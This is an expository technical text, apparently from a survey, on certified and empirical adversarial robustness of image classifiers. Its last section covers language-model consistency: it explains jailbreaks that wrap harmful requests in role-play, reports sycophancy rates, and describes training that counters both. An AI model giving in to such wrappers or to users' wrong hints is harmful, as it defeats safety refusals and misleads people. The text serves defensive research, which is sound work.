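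Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class has probability p > 1/2 under this noise, the prediction of g cannot change within the L2 radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the bell-curve point with a share p of the probability below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

This formula assumes the worst case, in which the runner-up receives all the remaining votes. If p_B is the runner-up's actual probability, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). With 50% for the top class, 10% for the runner-up and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.32 and the simplified one gives zero.

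The theorem follows from considering the worst possible f for a fixed perturbation v. The top class, A, still wins at x + v if its probability there is above 1/2. We know only that f returns A with probability p when the noise is centred on x. The worst f consistent with this makes A as unlikely as possible when the noise is centred on x + v. It must give other classes a share 1 − p of the noise around x, and it lowers A's probability most by choosing the points whose probability density grows by the largest factor when the centre moves to x + v. These are the points furthest in the direction of v.

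The worst possible f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to v, at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Only the noise along v matters for this classifier. Moving the centre by ‖v‖ towards the boundary reduces the probability of A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖v‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves A with a probability of at least 61%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible with two classes unless one knows more about f, since the flat-boundary classifier really does change its prediction just beyond R.

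Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of each class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, whatever f is. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the transformed values are 1.28 and −1.28, a margin of 2.56. For σ = 0.5, each value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the margin shrinks by at most 4 per unit, and the radius is again 2.56/4 = 0.64.

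The certificate applies only to g. The base classifier f may still change its label at a point very close to x, as long as such points are too rare to change the result of the vote. If a supplier computes certificates with the vote but ships f alone to save computing time, the certificates do not apply to the shipped network.

### What a finite number of votes can certify

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses a sample of votes. Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses 100 votes to pick the likely winning class. It then uses a fresh set of 100,000 votes to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's probability, which replaces p in the formula. If the bound is 1/2 or lower, the program abstains.

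At a confidence level of 99.9%, each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius too large for the true g. If 10,000 images are certified, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most ten.

The number of votes also caps the radius. Suppose that all n votes agree. A class with probability p wins n votes in a row with probability pⁿ, so at 99.9% confidence one can only conclude that p is at least

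0.001^(1/n),

which is about 0.99993 for n = 100,000. The certificate is then 3.8σ, even if f is a constant classifier and the true radius is infinite. With 10,000 votes the cap is 3.2σ. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, which uses 10,000 votes and σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, therefore cannot certify any image beyond a radius of about 0.80. More votes help only slowly, and reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 of them.

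Raising σ raises the cap on the radius, but the added noise obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet network at a radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and classified 67% of unperturbed images correctly. Their best at a radius of 3 used σ = 1 and classified 44% correctly.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2019-era graphics card. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes, but fewer votes mean more abstentions. Their program abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. An adversary can raise these rates by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that leaves the vote almost tied. The deployed program may then abstain even though the prediction of g has not changed.

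Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to avoid most of this computation. They approximate the network near x by a linear function, use it to derive an approximate distribution of the class probabilities, and draw the votes from that distribution. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. However, their confidence bound covers sampling error but not approximation error, so their certificates are not directly comparable with those obtained by running the network on noisy inputs.

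### Certified robust accuracy and its current values

Certified robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least ε. For a network with L2 constant L, this is simply the share of inputs whose true class leads by more than √2 · L · ε. Under smoothing, an abstention counts as a failure. *LiST* (2026) places the measure in a chain of inequalities:

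certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under a particular attack.

For smoothing, the lower bound carries the small failure probability of the sampled certificates.

The best recent smoothing results come from removing noise before classification. Ordinary classifiers perform badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier f. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned pictures still differ from real ones, and trained the classifier on the cases where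 the denoiser estimates the noise least accurately.

All radii in the table are L2 distances for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Method | Radius | Certified robust accuracy | Accuracy without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 108/255 ≈ 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, Carlini and colleagues | 0.25 | 79.3% | 91.2% |
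| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, Carlini and colleagues | 0.5 | 65.5% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |

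Smoothing is clearly ahead on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues' first result at a radius of 1 was 37%. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) likewise reports that its faster method beat every ImageNet competitor except those that use diffusion models. The CIFAR-10 results for the two families are at different radii, but they can be partly compared because certified robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. The smoothed classifier reaches 65.5% at a radius of 0.5, so it must reach at least 65.5% at 0.42, where the Lipschitz network reaches 55.8%.

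This lead needs several qualifications. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their figures have a standard error of four to five points. Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, on 1,000 images, is not significantly different from the 74% in the table. The smoothed classifiers use large pretrained models, so part of their advantage may come from extra data. Certifying an image with a Lipschitz network takes one run and has no sampling error, while smoothing needs 10,000 runs or more per image.

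A buyer should also check whether figures reported at different radii come from the same network. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii, and the one for radius 1 is 16 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images.

### Why L2 and L∞ figures are not comparable

The 35.49% from the 2026 verifier competition covers much larger perturbations than the 81.7% in the table, although its L∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is numerically smaller than the table's L2 radius of 36/255. An L∞ perturbation can change all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 at once, which gives it an L2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An L2 certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover that whole L∞ ball. An L2 certificate of 36/255 guarantees an L∞ radius of only about 0.65/255, less than one brightness step.

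The L∞ ball of radius 8/255 and the L2 ball of radius 36/255 do not contain each other, so comparing certificates for the two does not show which network is more robust. The L2 radius needed to cover an L∞ ball grows with image size. For ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, an L2 certificate must reach about 6.1 to cover the L∞ ball of radius 4/255, but smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 votes can certify at most 3.8.

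Pixel scaling can cause a similar confusion under a single norm. Carlini and colleagues use diffusion models that take pixel values from −1 to 1, which makes every distance twice as large as on a 0-to-1 scale, so they halve their radii before reporting them.

### Robust but not certifiable, and the reverse

Certified robust accuracy depends on the certificate method as well as on the network. The toy network at (−1, 0) has a true radius of 0.75 whether a certifier returns 0.25 or nothing. For this reason, Brau and colleagues treat being robust and being certifiable as independent. An adversarially trained network may be hard to fool even if the product of its layer constants gives a radius close to zero. The linear classifier with 3,072 weights of 1 is certifiable but not robust. Its score changes by at most about 55 per unit of L2 distance, so an image with a score of 0.5 has an exact certificate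 of 0.009, and an adversary can change its label with an invisible perturbation.

Verification determines whether an existing network is robust, whereas smoothing and Lipschitz design change the classifier and certify the changed version. A low certified figure for an existing network can therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the certifier's bound is loose. Replacing the network with a certifiable one may reduce accuracy without making the classifier harder to attack.

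Certificates can also help an attacker. Cullen and colleagues point out that someone who sees the certified radius for an input knows that no point within it will change the label, and can start the search beyond it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

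## Searching for counterexamples and reading robust accuracy

Few large classifiers have useful certificates at the usual radii, so most of what people know about their robustness comes from attacks, programs that search the perturbation set for a counterexample. A single counterexample is enough to refute robustness, but a failed search doesn't establish it if the attack could have missed one.

### Bounding robust accuracy from both sides

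Fix a network, a perturbation set and a test set, and consider three groups of correctly classified test inputs:

- C contains the inputs that a sound verifier has proved robust.
- R contains the inputs that are robust, whether or not anyone can prove it.
- E contains the inputs for which a particular attack found no counterexample.

Every input in C belongs to R, because a sound verifier proves only true properties. Every input in R belongs to E, because a robust input has no counterexample for the attack to find. Dividing the size of each group by the size of the test set gives

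certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The two bounds can be very close. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network, trained to be easy to verify, with 32.24% certified and 32.64% empirical robust accuracy at an L∞ radius of 8/255. The bounds differ by only 40 of the 10,000 test images, though the network classifies just 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has no certificates, so its robust accuracy could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 73.71%, its accuracy under attack.

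The ordering is guaranteed only if both figures come from the same test inputs. If one team certifies 1,000 images and another attacks a different 1,000, the order can be reversed by chance.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the true label. For an L∞ ball of radius ε, Mądry and colleagues write each step as

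x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) ).

In words, the attack does the following:

1. It starts at the benign input x, or at a random point in the ball.
2. It computes the gradient ∇L, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each coordinate.
3. It moves every coordinate by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It applies the projection Π, which returns any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value, or out of its valid range, to the nearest allowed value.
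5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and may then start again from another random point.

On the toy network m(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5, the attack can simply try to lower m. At (1, 0) the gradient of m is (2, 0), so only x1 moves. With ε = 0.8 and α = 0.3, x1 goes from 1 to 0.7, then to 0.4, then to 0.1, which the projection returns to 0.2. m falls from 1.5 to 0.9, 0.3 and finally −0.1, so the label changes from A to B. With ε = 0.74 the attack stops at x1 = 0.26, where m is 0.02. No perturbation of that size can change the label, because the true radius is 0.75.

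An attack that moved only x2 would never succeed. As x2 moves away from 0, one ReLU's input rises by as much as the other's falls, so m stays at 1.5 until x2 reaches 1 or −1, and then increases. A tester who used this attack would report perfect robustness at every radius.

PGD can fail in a similar way. At (−1, 0) the network predicts B and both ReLUs return zero, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts there never moves. Yet at (−0.2, 0.8), which is 0.8 away, the network predicts A, with m = 0.1. Random starts usually fix this. About 14% of the points in the ball of radius 0.8 have a non-zero gradient that leads to a counterexample, so 20 random starts find one about 95% of the time.

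Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, since later attacks lowered its robust accuracy only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but many other defences did much worse.

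### Why AutoAttack fixes everything in advance

PGD leaves the loss, the step size and the number of steps and restarts to the user, who is often the developer of the defence under test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could overestimate robustness. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every network:

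- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if progress has been poor, for example if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss.
- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search with another loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again trying nine wrong classes.
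- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It sees the network's scores but never uses gradients.

An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Combining equally strong attacks can still lower the measured robust accuracy, because they may break different inputs. If one attack breaks inputs 1 to 50 out of 100 and another breaks inputs 31 to 80, robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 20% under both.

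The second loss is there because the cross-entropy has a numerical weakness. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no prediction, but it turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 200. The other classes' probabilities are then around 10^−87, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, avoids this by dividing one difference of scores by another:

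DLR = −(score of the true class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 10, 7 and 4, where 10 is the true class's score, this is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the result.

The table shows how differently the four attacks can perform. Each figure is the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a network still classifies correctly under the attack, at an L∞ radius of about 8/255.

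| Defence | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Controlling neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The level-set network has the scaling problem, so APGD-CE hardly affected it. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes its scores jump as the input changes. FAB failed on it completely, and the attack that doesn't use gradients did best.

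AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 non-random networks. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported result, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't argue that it is the strongest possible attack.

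### When gradients mislead

Many of the inflated figures came from defences that made gradients useless without removing the counterexamples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the mechanisms:

- **Shattered gradients** come from a step with no usable slope. Rounding every pixel to a few brightness levels is an example, since a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. An attacker can run the real rounding step but compute the gradient as if it weren't there.
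- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomly alter the input or the network, so each gradient points somewhere else. An attacker can average many of them. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step against three such networks and got figures 5.9 to 26.5 points below the reported ones.
- **Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from defences that feed outputs back in as inputs many times. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, only about 10^−15 of it is left.

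The problem persists in defences that clean each image with a diffusion model. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites work showing that their robust accuracy falls sharply once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples the defence's randomness enough times. This doesn't affect smoothing certificates that use diffusion models, because those rest on a theorem.

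Several checks can reveal a misleading gradient or a weak search:

- An attack that uses gradients should normally beat one that doesn't. Square Attack's lead on k-winners-take-all is a warning sign. It isn't conclusive, since Square Attack also gave the lowest single figure on eight of nine MNIST networks.
- Dividing all scores by a constant changes no predictions. If it makes the attack much stronger, as it did for the level-set network, the original result was a numerical artefact.
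- At an L∞ radius of 0.5 an adversary can turn every image grey. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy there is at most 10%, so a higher figure means that the attack is failing.
- Counterexamples made for a similar network may work on the defended one. RobustBench lists a network with a neural ODE block, a layer defined by a differential equation, that scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding counterexamples made for the network it was built from lowered this to 64.20%.

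A network that passes these checks may still have undiscovered counterexamples. Talluri cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

### How much the choice of attack changes the result

The October 2026 experiments of Shirian and colleagues show the effect on a single network, an ordinary ImageNet transformer attacked with an L1 radius of 20. The network classified 800 of 1,000 unperturbed images correctly, and they measured each attack's success rate on those 800. The last column converts these rates to robust accuracy over all 1,000 images.

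| Attack | Success on correctly classified images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 63.50% | 29.2% |
| SLIDE | 71.12% | 23.1% |
| FMN-L1 | 76.00% | 19.2% |
| APGD-L1, no colour value changing by more than 32/255 | 78.75% | 17.0% |

The extra limit in the last row only removes options from the adversary, so every counterexample found under it was also available to the unrestricted APGD-L1. APGD-L1 must therefore have missed counterexamples for at least 122 images. The lowest figure, 17.0%, is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy for the full L1 ball, and the true value may be lower.

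An attack's success rate also depends heavily on how it enforces the limit on perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with changes capped at 16/255, FMN-L1 succeeded on 91.94% of images when it respected the cap throughout the search. When Shirian and colleagues let it search without the cap and clipped the finished perturbations, it succeeded on 3.83%. Both versions produced perturbations within the same limit, but a tester who saw only the second result would wrongly conclude that the network resists almost all such perturbations.

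Attack choice also affects comparisons between networks. Reznik ran 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at an L∞ radius of 4/255. One network scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while another scored 46.0% and 43.1%, so the two attacks rank them differently. But the second network leads by only seven images under AutoAttack, which could easily be chance. For perturbations that change a limited number of pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports ImageNet results 1.8 to 13.9 points lower than those of an established random search.

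### Present standings on RobustBench

For each network, RobustBench gives the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found. RobustBench invites attacks designed for a particular defence, partly to catch defences that happen to do well against AutoAttack in particular. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 entries at an L∞ radius of 8/255. MeanSparse is an operator that developers add to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values.

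| Rank | Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 7 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| 99 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse improves both networks in the AutoAttack column, but the gain disappears once the attack uses an approximate gradient for the added operator. The gain also disappeared on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, where MeanSparse raised the top network's AutoAttack figure from 42.67% to 44.78% and the approximate-gradient attack then lowered it to 42.25%. These figures are all upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, but no evidence remains that it helps.

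*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) analyses the same leaderboard and ranks the MeanSparse version as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, with 93.6% accuracy on unperturbed images and 75.28% robust accuracy. The ranking uses only the AutoAttack column. The averages over all 98 defended networks in this category are 87.49% and 53.44%, but these include networks from 2018 onwards, so they describe the field's history better than its current state. Some of the paper's figure captions are wrong. One states that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% accuracy on unperturbed images, which contradicts both the average and the leaderboard. RobustBench itself is the better source for a particular network's figures.

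### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel's main contribution is to compare defended networks with ordinary ones. On unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, the 98 defended networks are on average 12.01 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.50%. For the ten most robust networks, the gap is 5.85 points. Part of the average gap comes from architecture, since the best ordinary classifiers use different ones. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the defended networks are on average 7.59 points less accurate.

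The matched comparison is approximate because only 41 of the 96 matched CIFAR-10 networks have a published ordinary accuracy for exactly the same architecture. Bunzel used a related architecture for the rest. Using only the exact matches changes the average loss on CIFAR-10 little, to 7.92 points. On CIFAR-100, which has just ten exact matches, the same restriction lowers the average loss from 17.47 to 13.96 points.

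The baselines also come from different sources and training methods. Bunzel uses an accuracy of 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but RobustBench measured 94.78% for the one it tested. A defended network of this architecture with 92.16% accuracy is therefore either 3.8 or 2.6 points less accurate, depending on the baseline. Many defended networks were also trained on millions of synthetic images that weren't used to train the ordinary ones, and this extra data may hide part of the accuracy lost to the defense. To measure that loss, a buyer needs an ordinary network with the same architecture and training data.

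### Measuring how hard counterexamples are to find

Robust accuracy treats an input with one counterexample the same as an input with billions. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, propose a measure called adversarial sparsity to tell them apart. For L2 perturbations of length ε, they pick a random direction and measure the angle the attack must turn from it to find a counterexample. The sparsity of an input is this angle averaged over many directions, so a larger value means counterexamples are harder to find.

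For L∞, they start from a random perturbation that changes every coordinate by +ε or −ε. They then let the attack alter more and more coordinates, in random order, until it succeeds. The sparsity is the average number of coordinates it needs. In both versions, they estimate the threshold by binary search, running PGD within the restricted set, usually for 100 random directions per input.

An undefended CIFAR-10 network had an L2 sparsity of 0.180 radians, or about 10 degrees, at ε = 0.5. Its L∞ sparsity was 56.8 of the 3,072 coordinates at a radius of about 8/255. Adversarially trained networks had L2 sparsities above 0.5 radians and L∞ sparsities above 200 coordinates. Olivier and Raj also tested old defences that strong attacks reduce to 0% robust accuracy. JPEG compression raised the L∞ sparsity to 80.9 but lowered the L2 sparsity to 0.161. It therefore seems to remove some L∞ counterexamples,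 while its apparent protection against L2 attacks probably came from misleading gradients.

Sparsity may partly measure distance to the decision boundary instead of the number of counterexamples. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the input. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest attack, so a perturbation of size ε in that direction must turn by an angle whose sine is about r/ε to reach the boundary. For the undefended network, 0.180 radians would correspond to a boundary about 0.09 away. If the boundary were flat, sparsity would give no information beyond r.

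Sparsity is also difficult to compare between robust networks, because Olivier and Raj average it only over inputs that have counterexamples. One network with 65.83% robust accuracy had an L∞ sparsity of 202, while another with 47.19% had 277. The more robust network may have no counterexamples for the easier inputs, which would leave only the most fragile ones in its average. The estimate also relies on PGD, so a weak search makes sparsity look too high. Sparsity is useful for studying why a defence fails, but an adversary needs only one counterexample, and Olivier and Raj agree that robust accuracy should remain the main measure for strong defences.

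### What a reported figure must state

A percentage labelled "robust accuracy" can be interpreted only if the report also gives the following:

- **The comparison label.** The report should say whether the perturbed prediction must match the original input's true label, the network's own original prediction or the perturbed input's true label.
- **The norm.** For a perturbation set that isn't a ball, the report should define the set in full.
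- **The radius.** This includes the pixel scale, such as 0 to 1 or −1 to 1.
- **The attack.** This includes its version, steps, restarts and any changes. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used AutoAttack without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, and its figures came out about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. For a defence with random or non-differentiable parts, the report should explain how the attack computed gradients.
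- **The test set.** The number of inputs and the way the tester chose them both matter. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points.
- **The treatment of inputs already misclassified.** RobustBench counts them as failures. Bartoldson and colleagues' network keeps the correct label on 73.71% of all test images, but on 78.7% of those it classified correctly to begin with. A report of attack success usually covers only the second group.

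A complete statement for that network would be "The network correctly classifies 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under the standard AutoAttack at an L∞ radius of 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Images misclassified without an attack count as failures."

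## Stating and testing consistency for language models

An image classifier's robust accuracy depends on a norm, a radius and a true label for each input. A language model takes a prompt and generates text, so all three need substitutes. To be consistent, a model that answers a plain question correctly should still answer it correctly when the user hints at a wrong answer, and a model that refuses a dangerous request should still refuse it when the user presents it as fiction. Sycophancy is giving in to the hint, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal.

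### Replacing distance and equality

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of characters or tokens an adversary changes doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. For example, adding "in" to "edible" reverses the correct answer to "Which of these mushrooms are edible?", but a role-play story can put hundreds of words around a request without changing it. Researchers studying consistency therefore usually list the allowed changes instead of setting a radius. A tester writes clean prompts and a set of wrappers, such as sentences in which the user suggests an answer. The perturbation set of a prompt x contains its wrapped versions.

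Testers compare a property of the model's replies, such as whether it refuses or which option it chooses. They don't require identical text, because two equally good refusals may have almost no sentences in common. A person, a simple program or another language model may judge each reply for the property.

Models usually sample their replies at random, so the same prompt can produce different ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over outputs, and separates measures that compare distributions from measures that count changed verdicts. The need to compare whole distributions is one reason why *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls current definitions of robustness vague. If s(x) is the probability that the judge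 accepts a reply to x, one workable requirement is

s(x') ≥ s(x) − δ for every allowed x'.

Unlike probabilistic robustness, this requirement covers every allowed prompt, and only the replies are random. The tolerance δ must be small if users can retry. If a wrapped prompt produces a harmful reply 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use several measures for multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer:

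- The sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses the suggested answer.
- The biased reasoning rate subtracts the share on which it chooses that answer without the suggestion, which removes ordinary mistakes.
- The invariance rate is the share of pairs in which the clean and wrapped prompts get the same answer.

Like consistency for classifiers, the invariance rate can be measured without knowing the correct answers. It can understate a model's consistency when replies are sampled at random. If a model chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time on both prompts, it behaves identically on them, but answers sampled from each will match only 58% of the time. Han and colleagues avoid this by turning off random sampling during the test.

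### Context that should change the answer

These measures assume that the clean and wrapped prompts have the same right answer, just as corrupted-instance risk is a good substitute for error-region risk only if the true label is constant in the ball. This assumption can easily fail, as an example adapted from Han and colleagues' safety tests shows. A request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes is harmless, but if the user adds that the snack is for a 20-month-old, the reply should change, because whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard at that age. Training a model to ignore the child's age would make its replies more consistent, but it would also make the model more likely to give an unsafe recipe.

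Researchers' training pairs can include doubtful cases. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, pair a question about how to handle a small emergency fund with the same question from a user who is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Training on this pair teaches the model to give both users the same advice. A good adviser might still recommend a savings account, but the user's attitude to risk is relevant and the reply should at least address it.

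### Training a model to ignore a cue

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) turns the requirement into a training method. Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped one that adds an irrelevant cue. The clean prompt might ask for 2 + 2 and offer two answers, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user likes the wrong one. The model learns to respond to the wrapped prompt as it already responds to the clean one, so nobody has to write the ideal replies.

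Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the output. The current model generates a reply y to the clean prompt. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, then minimises

−log Pr[ y | wrapped prompt ],

which is small when the model is likely to give the same reply to the wrapped prompt.

Activation consistency training (ACT), Irpan and colleagues' own method, works on the model's internal values. A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it at every layer. These vectors make up the residual stream. Write h_θ(p, t, l) for the vector at token t after layer l when a model with parameters θ reads prompt p. The ACT loss is the average over t and l of

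‖ h_θ(wrapped, t, l) − h_θ₀(clean, t, l) ‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the parameters before training. The clean vectors are fixed targets, so training can reduce the loss only by moving the wrapped vectors towards them. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically. ACT doesn't use any replies.

Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching these vectors would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on wrapped questions and overwrote its vectors at every layer and prompt position with those from the clean question. The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time without this patching, 65% with a single layer patched, and 86% with every layer patched.

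The 86% is probably close to the best possible result. Gemma 2 2B answers 61.0% of the plain questions correctly, so if its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, it picks any particular one about 13% of the time without a suggestion. Patching therefore seems to remove nearly all of the suggestion's effect. ACT training raised the figure only to 64.0%, less than half of the improvement from patching.

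### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

In the sycophancy experiments, Irpan and colleagues trained models on several question sets and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer, followed by its accuracy on questions without a suggested answer.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
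|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

Both methods clearly helped the Gemma models, mostly without reducing accuracy. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Flash on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, rather than on its own replies, its accuracy dropped to 66.4%.

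For jailbreaks, they wrapped harmful requests in role-play and similar framings. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of wrapped harmful requests from the ClearHarm dataset that the model fulfilled. The second is the percentage of harmless requests from WildJailbreak, which resemble jailbreaks in style, that it answered.

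| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 95.2 | 2.1 / 92.2 | 16.9 / 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 93.3 | 3.5 / 90.5 | 13.5 / 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 98.1 | 33.7 / 92.4 | 72.4 / 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 97.1 | 11.0 / 89.4 | 56.3 / 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 98.1 | 2.9 / 73.1 | 52.2 / 95.2 |

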